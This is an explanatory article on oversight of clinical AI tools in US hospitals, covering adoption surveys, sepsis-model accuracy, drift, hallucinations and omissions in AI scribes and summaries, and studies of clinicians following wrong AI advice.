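# Clinical oversight of AI systems that give wrong medical output: detection, escalation and accountability

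## Clinical AI in hospitals and the people who oversee it

A clinical AI tool is software that uses a trained model to produce output relevant to a patient's care, such as a risk score, a finding on a scan, a draft note, a summary of a record, or an answer to a medical question. Most US hospitals now run several of these tools, and all of them are sometimes wrong. Clinical oversight is the work of catching wrong output before it hurts a patient, dealing with the tool that produced it, and deciding who is accountable for any harm. Hospitals do most of this work through arrangements they built for human mistakes and faulty equipment, some of which suit AI poorly.

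### The main kinds of tool

Risk prediction has the longest history in hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, define predictive AI as statistical analysis and machine learning that classifies individuals or gives each one a risk score. For example, a tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, calculates a score from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main record-keeping software. If the score passes a threshold, the tool alerts the nurse or doctor looking after the patient. Other models estimate the risk of a fall on the ward or of a return to hospital after discharge, and the staff who arrange follow-up care may be the only people who see those scores.

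An image-reading tool checks an X-ray, CT scan or other medical image and reports suspected findings, often by marking the image or flagging the scan to move it up the queue. The radiologist sees this output, but the doctor who ordered the scan usually sees only the radiologist's report and may not know that software was involved.

Most of the newer tools use generative AI, which produces new text. The most common is the ambient scribe, which records the conversation between clinician and patient and turns it into a structured note for the EHR. The clinician should read, correct and sign the note. Hospitals buy scribes largely to save time. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review of digital tools in emergency care, cites a multisite study in which clinicians spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. This saving is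 modest, and clinicians who check each note closely will lose some of it.

Summarising tools condense months of notes, letters and test results into a short account for a nurse starting a shift, a doctor receiving a transferred patient, or a patient going home. People read the summary because they have no time for the whole record, so a missing item is hard to notice. Other tools draft replies to patients. When a patient writes to the care team through the hospital's online portal, an assistant inside the EHR produces what HIT Consultant (2026), a trade publication, describes as a first-pass reply for the clinician to review. The patient sees only the version that the clinician sends.

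Clinicians also put questions directly to large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. They sometimes include details of the case, and they get a fluent answer back. Some of these models are built into hospital software. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a study of nurses' use of generative AI, contrasts these embedded systems, which organisations select and manage, with general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which any clinician can open for free. A hospital may have no record that a clinician has consulted a general chatbot.

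AI agents go beyond drafting and advice by working towards a goal through a series of steps in other software, such as finding a free appointment, booking it and messaging the patient. They make changes in hospital systems, and a person may see a change only after it has taken effect. In a July 2026 commentary on patient safety, the National Academy of Medicine, a US body that advises on health policy, describes health systems as increasingly open to AI in routine clinical work, including autonomous agents that manage complex processes.

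### How many hospitals and doctors use them

The best national figures come from a 2025 survey of US hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 of them and weighted the results to represent the country. They found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. Hospitals with any AI reported about nine uses on average, out of sixteen on the questionnaire. The main clinical ones were:

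| Use | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ambient scribes | 73% |
| Predicting inpatients' risks or likely course | 70% |
| Identifying high-risk outpatients | 59% |
| Help with interpreting images | 55% |
| Clinical decision support (advice to clinicians, from either kind of AI) | 54% |
| Portal messages to patients | 42% |
| Recommending treatments | 41% |
| Discharge summaries for patients | 34% |
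| Record summaries for nursing handoff | 33% |

The share of hospitals using generative AI integrated with the EHR roughly doubled in a year, from 32% in 2024, according to an earlier study, to 61% in 2025. After adjusting for size, ownership and other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that small rural hospitals were less likely than others to have predictive AI, but found no clear gap for generative AI. Hospitals with few specialists to check AI tools are therefore adopting generative AI at about the same pace as other hospitals.

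These numbers need careful reading because one well-informed person answered for each hospital, and a "yes" could mean a tool in every ward or in one clinic. HIT Consultant cites a Deloitte report in which about 30% of surveyed health systems ran generative AI at scale in selected areas and 2% had deployed it across the whole organisation. The two surveys are roughly consistent if most hospitals use these tools in some areas but few use them throughout.

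The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of doctors used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The association's headline figure of 81% also counts doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.) The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the share in 2024. Doctors also used AI to summarize patients' charts (28%), draft replies to patients (19%) and help with diagnosis (17%). *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a survey that found more than half of physicians were using AI daily by November 2026. The survey came from Doximity, which runs an online network for doctors and offers them AI tools, so it has an interest in reporting high use.

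Usage logs don't rely on self-report. In October 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital published a study of OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions. The study covered 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly about treatment and management. Clinicians often asked about matters outside their own specialty, where they most need help but are least likely to recognise a bad answer.

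### Harm, near misses and layers of defence

Hospitals already have terms for things that go wrong. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), defines a patient safety event as any process, action or omission that harms or could harm a patient. Harm here means unintended physical or emotional injury that medical care caused or contributed to, and that leads to extra monitoring, treatment, a hospital stay or death. A near miss is an event that someone caught in time or that happened to do no damage. For example, if a scribe puts the wrong dose in a note, it is a near miss if the doctor corrects it before signing, but harm if the patient takes that dose and becomes ill.

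Near misses are worth collecting because they are often more common than harmful events and reveal the same weaknesses without harming a patient. If staff correct an error without reporting it, the fault remains in place for the next patient.

The usual model of how hospitals prevent harm comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice stops most errors but has holes, and harm follows when the holes line up. Suppose a scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of a note. The doctor might notice before signing. If not, the pharmacist might see the allergy elsewhere in the record, or the nurse might ask the patient about allergies before giving the drug. The patient is harmed only if all of these checks fail.

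The Swiss cheese model works best when the layers of defense are independent of each other, and AI can weaken that independence. Once the doctor has signed the faulty note, a second tool may use it to write the nurse's handoff summary, and a third may use it to draft a reply to the patient. Several people then check the case against texts that all stem from the same omission.

Safeguards also depend on people being willing to speak up. In a just culture, staff can report honest mistakes, including their own, without punishment, while reckless conduct still has consequences. A doctor who has signed an AI scribe's note with an invented symptom in it has, on paper, made the mistake personally. If reporting it invites blame, the doctor has every reason to correct the note quietly, and the hospital will not learn that its scribe is inventing symptoms. The National Academy of Medicine commentary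 reviewed the national safety strategies of six countries, including the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and concluded that they emphasised just culture without putting it into effect consistently or at scale. All six strategies also predate the wide use of generative AI.

### The people involved

The bedside clinician is the doctor, nurse or other professional who treats the patient and decides whether to act on a tool's output. An issue brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, argues that many AI tools turn the clinician from the direct decision-maker into a supervisor of automated decisions. The brief compares this change to the arrival of autopilots in the 1970s and 1980s, when pilots began to miss warnings, trust the system too much and lose manual skill. Research, redesign and training later reduced those problems.

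The patient safety officer runs the system staff use to report events, and leads or coordinates the investigations. The chief medical officer (CMO) is the executive responsible for the quality and safety of medical care. The chief medical information officer (CMIO), also a clinician, is in charge of clinical software and records, and is often the person best able to explain software faults to doctors and clinical concerns to engineers. The chief information security officer (CISO) protects the hospital's systems and data, and becomes involved when tampering or a breach might have caused a wrong output.

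An AI governance committee approves, oversees and retires a hospital's AI tools. Chang and colleagues found that 66% of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 had a dedicated committee or task force accountable for evaluating it. Joyce and colleagues recommend that each tool also have one owner who knows the clinical work and another who knows the technology, even when the hospital bought the tool.

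The board sits above the executives, oversees the whole hospital and has to satisfy itself that management is controlling these risks. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) described governing predictive models as an emerging priority for boards, which suggests that many had only recently taken it up.

The vendor builds and updates the tool and usually knows far more than the hospital about how it works. Many hospitals use more than one vendor. In the survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI had models from their EHR developer, while 85% of those with generative AI had models from other outside companies. When text passes from one vendor's AI scribe into another vendor's summary, neither company sees the whole path of an error.

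### Why AI errors are hard to see

A fault in a model can recur in every patient whose data look the same, on every ward that uses the tool, whereas a tired doctor who misreads a chart makes one mistake about one patient. Each clinician sees only a few of the model's errors, and each one can look like an ordinary lapse. Joyce and colleagues warn that hospitals may fail to identify such consistent errors, and that the usual event-reporting systems may not capture them. Their example is a risk model trained on skewed data that underestimates the danger to non-white patients. Those patients get fewer alerts and slower care, but nobody on the ward sees a wrong output because the error is a missing alert.

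Patients and their families are often the first to notice a problem with their care, but they are less able than usual to help catch AI errors because most clinical AI works out of their sight. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 and found that 46% were unsure whether AI had been used in their healthcare (Fierce Healthcare, *53% of US adults feel they have no say*). The survey covered adults in general, so the figure for hospital patients could be higher or lower. Nearly three-quarters of respondents said it was extremely or very important that providers tell them when they use AI (Mukherjee, 2026, *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use*). A patient who does not know about the tool can still complain that a visit summary is wrong, but the complaint will probably name the doctor rather than the tool.

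Staff can also miss an AI tool's role in an error. Some do not know which parts of their software use AI, and a vendor's update may change how a tool behaves with no sign on the screen. Errors can be hard to spot because, as AHRQ notes, these tools can produce text that looks plausible but is clinically inappropriate. Hospitals that have not adapted their incident forms may have no place to record that a tool was involved. An investigator then files the case as a documentation error or a missed diagnosis, which may be accurate but does not mention the software.

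The first safeguard against a wrong output is generally the clinician who reads it, whose chance of catching the error depends partly on how the hospital has designed that review. Errors the clinician misses may show up later, when the hospital monitors the tool's performance or when a staff member files a report and the patient safety officer investigates. If the problem looks serious, staff escalate it to someone with the authority to restrict the tool or switch it off, and the hospital searches for other patients who may have been affected. The security team joins in if an attack or a breach is possible. After that, the remaining questions are who is accountable for the error within the hospital and who is legally liable for it.

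## How clinical AI output goes wrong

Clinicians who check AI output have to look for several kinds of fault. A risk score can be too high or too low, and its accuracy can change after the hospital installs the tool. Generated text can include things nobody said and omit things someone did say. Some output is correct but arrives after the doctor has acted, or sits in a part of the record where the next reader won't look.

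### False alarms and missed cases

The hospital chooses the threshold score at which a prediction tool alerts staff. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but sets off more false alarms. It therefore raises sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags) and lowers specificity (the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag). The share of alerts that are correct is called the positive predictive value. It depends on sensitivity and specificity, but also heavily on how common the condition is.

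Suppose 1,000 patients come through a hospital and 5% of them have sepsis. The tool has 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of the 50 patients with sepsis, it flags 30 and misses 20. Of the 950 without sepsis, it wrongly flags 10%, or 95 people. Staff therefore get 125 alerts, of which 30 are correct, or 24%. The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

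If only 2% of the patients have sepsis, the same tool produces 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so its positive predictive value drops to 11%.

The best-studied example is the sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large US developer of EHR software. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test run by people other than the developer on their own patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two emergency departments in Houston, reports that in the Michigan test, at standard alert thresholds, the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and 12% of its alerts were correct. Epic's own results had looked better, partly because the company counted cases differently. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate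 than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it identified sepsis from billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise to be useful in care.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own patient records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at nine hospitals in four US health systems. To make the sites comparable, they set the threshold at each site to the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

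| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Threshold score | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest specificity of the four, but four out of five patients flagged there did not have sepsis, because so few of its patients had the condition. The new version was still a clear improvement on the original model. At the same 60% sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the patients the original flagged had sepsis. However, according to Epic's figures for August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

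The table counts each flagged patient once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. When Wong and colleagues counted individual scores instead, they estimated that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. That workload might be acceptable if each check takes a minute and some of the patients get antibiotics sooner, but the study did not measure whether patients did any better.

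The missed cases are harder to count. The threshold was set so that the model would miss 40% of sepsis cases, and the true share is probably higher. The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan these made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as misses, sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%, although doctors may have recognised many of these patients without help. The study's definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated does not appear in the figures.

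### Drift

Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time because patients, data or practice have changed, and it can happen even when the software stays the same. In the example above, a fall in sepsis from 5% to 2% of patients cut the share of correct alerts by more than half. Drift can also happen when the link between the tool's inputs and the disease changes. If a hospital starts ordering a blood test for everyone rather than only for patients who look ill, knowing that a patient had the test is no longer much use for predicting their risk.

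A model's accuracy can vary widely between hospitals. Researchers often summarise accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of Epic's first sepsis model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. If a hospital opens a cancer centre and starts treating more cancer patients, the model could therefore become less accurate there even though the software hasn't changed.

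A tool can also change the data that people use to judge it. For example, a false sepsis alarm may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics as a precaution. If the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, the record now meets the research definition of sepsis, and the false alarm is counted as correct. Wong and colleagues considered this possibility and found that sepsis rates at their sites had not changed after the new model was introduced, which suggests that the effect there was small. Clinicians on the ward are unlikely to notice gradual drift, so hospitals have to detect it mainly through monitoring.

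### Errors after a vendor update

An update can suddenly change a tool's behaviour, and even a better model can cause problems if the hospital doesn't adjust its settings. The Houston emergency departments ran Epic's first sepsis model with an alert threshold of 6, as Epic recommended. With the second version, which was more accurate, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was between 14 and 37, depending on the site. A hospital that installed the new version but left its threshold at 6 would have got far more false alarms than necessary.

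Generative tools are harder to track because the vendor can replace the whole language model behind them. Girish Nadkarni, a physician and AI researcher at Mount Sinai in New York, told ConsultantLive, a medical news site, that retraining and updates can shift these models' performance over time. Customers may not be able to tell when this has happened. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, some in June 2026 and most in August. None of the scribes provided a version number. Without one, a hospital can't easily link a run of bad notes to an update or rule out tampering as the cause of a sudden change.

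### Worse performance in some patient groups

A model trained on past records tends to be less accurate for patients who were rare in those records or whose illness shows up differently. An overall accuracy figure can hide this, because a small group has little effect on the average.

Wong and colleagues checked whether the second Epic model performed differently by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found that performance mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the study counted only sepsis that doctors had treated. If doctors tend to overlook sepsis in one group, a model trained on similar records could overlook it too, and the study would not detect the problem.

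Geography can cause the same kind of fault. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 AI responses to clinical notes in African primary care, and reviewers found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 3.4% of them. In one example, the model treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi, where readings are normally somewhat lower because the city is about 1,800 metres above sea level. The model also read "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. A local clinician would probably catch either mistake, but a hospital that tested the tool only on American records would miss both.

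### Hallucination

A hallucination is a statement in generated text that the record or conversation does not support. Language models generate likely words, and a detail can be likely even if nobody said it. The risk is greatest where the source has a gap. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues used, a patient with chest pain answered the allergy question inaudibly, and an AI scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who believed the note might have withheld it. Two of the three scribes also invented physical examinations for telephone consultations.

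Some errors start earlier, when the software transcribes speech. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). Nobody would act on that, but a wrong drug name that is real is more dangerous. One of the scribes in *One note in three*, for example, replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure medicine that nobody had mentioned.

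Language models can also make errors with numbers. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool built by a team in Taiwan. In testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The team judged the risk too high even with tighter instructions and a nurse's review, so they stopped using the model for that task and displayed the recorded vital signs directly.

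The largest recent measurement of hallucinations in record summaries comes from an August 2026 preprint by Mount Sinai researchers on Epic IP Insights, a generative tool inside the EHR. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters. The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into separate statements and checked them for hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on another five, and ran it on the remaining 671, where it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements.

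The 12% is therefore a share of statements, not of summaries. The average summary contained about 60 statements, of which about seven would have been flagged. The detector agreed with physicians on 97% of the statements in the five test summaries. If every disagreement had been a false flag, the true rate would be closer to 9%, but five summaries are too few to be sure of that. Trivial and dangerous errors also count equally toward the 12%. Yesil Science describes the flagged statements as fabricated, but an automated flag is not enough to establish that.

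The tool was also inconsistent. When it produced 385 summaries a second time, only 38% had the same meaning as the first version. Two clinicians could therefore read different accounts of the same patient, and an investigator who reruns the tool after an incident may not be able to reproduce the error.

### Omission

An omission leaves out something important. To notice it, the reader has to remember the missing fact or go back to the source. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. Most of the feedback was positive, but where the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. (One hallucination was serious: a summary called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when the record said "moderate",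 a difference that can affect whether the patient needs surgery.)

Some omissions occur because the tool doesn't use all of the patient's notes. The Mount Sinai summaries drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. This may be partly deliberate, since Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes what appears to be the same tool as one that analyses recent data and highlights important updates. Most of a long record is repetitive or out of date, so a good summary would skip much of it. But a clinician may mistake the summary for an account of the whole record and assume that it would have included an old drug reaction.

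Other omissions come from how a product builds its notes. One of the three scribes in *One note in three* repeatedly left out the diagnosis that the doctor had given the patient aloud. In one case the doctor suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice for it but not the diagnosis. The fault appeared in both of that product's note templates but not in the other two products, which suggests that it came from the product's design rather than chance.

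### How many errors are serious

Error rates for AI scribes vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors tried a scribe in the summer of 2024 and assessed 356 of the notes it drafted for them. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report accidental omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe included real remarks that it had misattributed or should have left out.

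Most of these errors were minor, such as a note that recorded the patient's ability to use a computer. But 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan, and another left out the patient's weight loss and fatigue. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 notes the scribe wrote during the two-month pilot would have contained such an error before the doctor's review.

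Fox and colleagues found more errors with a much more intensive search. They used AI models to go through 565 notes twelve times each, and had two models from different companies try to refute every important candidate error. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Excluding invented identities and dates, which access to the patient's record might have prevented, the figure was 24.8%. Two clinicians who checked samples of the findings upheld 32 of 33. The models graded 77% of the surviving errors as critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's care. That share is a poor guide to scribe errors in general, because the process had already discarded most of the minor ones. The consultations were also recorded or scripted for research and did not involve real patients, and the study's lead author works for an AI company, Composo.

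The difference between the two studies probably comes more from their methods than from the scribes. The doctors at Davis judged their notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form. The share of notes with an omission was similar in both studies, at 18% and 15%. In *One note in three*, the share of sampled notes counted as containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strictly the reviewing models applied the standard. When a hospital compares two vendors' published error rates, the difference may therefore reflect how the vendors measured errors more than how well their products work.

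A low error rate per sentence can still mean that many notes contain errors. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, and 44% of those hallucinations were classed as significant enough to affect diagnosis or management. If a note has 30 sentences and errors fall at random, about 36% of notes would contain at least one hallucination. The work came from Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe.

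### Comparison with human notes

Doctors make documentation errors too, so an AI error rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. *One note in three* cites a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The human rate is surprisingly high, which suggests either that doctors often write things nobody said or that the study defined hallucination very strictly.

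Studies of hospital summaries also tend to find more errors in the AI versions. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) had blinded reviewers compare both kinds for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. The AI summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies but about as many hallucination-type errors as the physicians' summaries, according to Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication. In a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York, residents changed less of the AI drafts than of physician-written ones, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts (Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*). The residents may therefore have edited the AI drafts less because they missed errors.

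Human notes also did better in a direct test of scribes. Researchers from the US Veterans Health Administration had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five simulated visits. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest for a patient with back pain, where HealthDay gives scores of 43.8 out of 50 for the humans and 20.3 for the AI. The gap may be smaller in ordinary practice, where clinicians write notes under time pressure between appointments.

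### Correct output at the wrong time or in the wrong place

A correct alert is of little use if the doctor has already acted. Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. In the Houston emergency departments, the median warning time before sepsis was zero minutes. The second version did better, with the median correct alert coming between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, depending on the health system. But at Oregon Health & Science University, at least a quarter of the correct alerts came no earlier than that sign.

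Text can be accurate and still mislead because of where it appears. In one consultation described in *One note in three*, the doctor told a patient to seek urgent help if they suddenly gained weight, which can be a sign of worsening heart failure. The scribe kept the warning but attached it to the instruction for booking a routine appointment. The Dutch cardiologists found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in one of their own draft notes after a patient had talked about cancer treatment. The chemotherapy was real, but the line implied that the cardiologist had recommended it, and another doctor reading the signed note would have had no reason to doubt that.

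## How often clinicians follow wrong AI advice

Hospitals rely heavily on clinicians to catch wrong AI output before it affects a patient. Their success varies a lot, even within a single study. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes a trial in which doctors missed 4 of the 22 unsupported statements a model had added to its drafts, but missed 16 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. Results from other experiments vary just as widely, depending on the task, the kind of error and how the researchers count.

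### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following a tool's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the output when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Researchers have to measure both kinds of mistake, because a doctor can avoid over-reliance by ignoring every suggestion, or under-reliance by accepting every one.

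They can do so if clinicians first answer alone and then see the AI's answer. Two measures follow:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept ÷ all cases where the clinician was right and the AI was wrong

Ideally both would be 100%. Cases where the clinician and the AI agree don't count towards either measure.

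In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used these measures to study 46 doctors from 21 countries who treat skin conditions. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. After recording an answer, the doctor saw the answer from CORA, a tool the researchers built, along with passages from the guidelines and textbooks it cited. The doctor marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed the original choice. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

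The table sorts the 736 decisions by who was right at the start. Some counts come from subtracting one published figure from another.

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

Relative AI reliance was therefore 110 out of 171 (64%), and relative self-reliance was 31 out of 48 (65%). The doctors were clearly using judgement, because people who always deferred to the tool would have scored close to 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second. But when the doctors started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, they gave up their answer about a third of the time.

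Doctors lost 61 correct answers through under-reliance on CORA and 17 through over-reliance. They would have scored 87.5% if they had copied CORA every time. But this is weak evidence for deferring to AI in practice, because the researchers used only questions for which CORA had classified the evidence it found as sufficient, which excluded hard questions that doctors would face on a ward.

### Wrong answers that come with sources

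Many clinical AI tools cite sources so that doctors can check their answers. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors were much more likely to keep a correct first answer when they thought the sources didn't support the AI's wrong one. When CORA was wrong, doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought none of the passages supported CORA's answer, and in 8 of 23 (35%) if they thought at least one did.

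The doctors had good reason to pay attention to the citations. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors who rated them saw support for its answer, and on 66% of the others. Doctors who had started with a wrong answer also took CORA's correct advice more often when they saw support for it (93 of 121 cases, compared with 17 of 50). But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and a doctor who reads it quickly may think they have checked the advice after confirming only the topic.

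These results don't prove that the citations caused the doctors to switch. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, and a doctor who was unsure of the first answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their mind. The groups were also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 35% figure runs from 17% to 53%. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study doesn't show whether doctors would have done better or worse without them.

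Over-reliance may be more common in everyday use than in this study, where the doctors had to commit to an answer before they saw CORA's and then judge each source. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. A clinician who opens a chart with an AI summary or risk score at the top also sees the AI's output first.

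### Doctors trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

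Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctor's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

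The averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the three with errors was about twice the average loss, or roughly 28 points.

That loss may combine two effects, which cannot be separated because no group worked without AI. Some doctors may have dropped a diagnosis they would have reached alone. Others may not have known the answer and lacked the help that the error-free group received. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced over-reliance without eliminating it.

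*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that compared wrong AI advice with no advice. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

### Drafts that doctors send or sign

Reviewing a draft differs from answering a question because the doctor often hasn't formed an independent answer to compare with it. Raj Ratwani directs research at MedStar Health, a US health system, on how people work with medical technology. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), he says 75% of physicians miss the error when an AI drafts a faulty reply to a patient.

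The figure appears to come from a simulation that Joshua Biro, Ratwani and others published in 2025 as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. PcMED Project's summary of the paper, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, gives an average miss rate of 66.6%. Only one physician dealt with all four errors.

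The 75% probably refers to the most dangerous of the four drafts, which gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only 5 of the 20 physicians caught this error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The errors in the other drafts were a misspelled medicine name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination and a failure to treat a possible blood clot as urgent.

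For each faulty draft, at least 65% of the physicians missed the error, but only 35% to 45% sent the draft unchanged. So at least a fifth of the physicians edited the draft and still left the error in. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

The two-thirds figure may overstate or understate the problem in a real clinic. The patients were fictitious, and a physician who knew the child might have been more alert, but one with a full inbox at the end of the day might be less careful than a study volunteer. The simulation also had no group writing replies from scratch, so it can't show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis without AI.

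The discharge trial mentioned at the start of this section randomised 153 patients at a paediatric emergency department to receive discharge documents that were either assembled by staff from templates or drafted by a language model for a doctor to review. The analysis covered 117 of them, 58 with AI drafts. Doctors edited 48 of those 58 drafts, but while their edits removed most of the unsupported additions, they left most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations in place.

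One likely reason is that an added claim makes doctors wonder where it came from, while a spelled-out abbreviation looks like tidying up. To catch a wrong expansion, the doctor has to remember or look up the original shorthand. The rates are uncertain because there were only 22 errors of each kind. The doctors caught 27% of the abbreviation errors, but a true rate from about 11% to 50% would fit the data.

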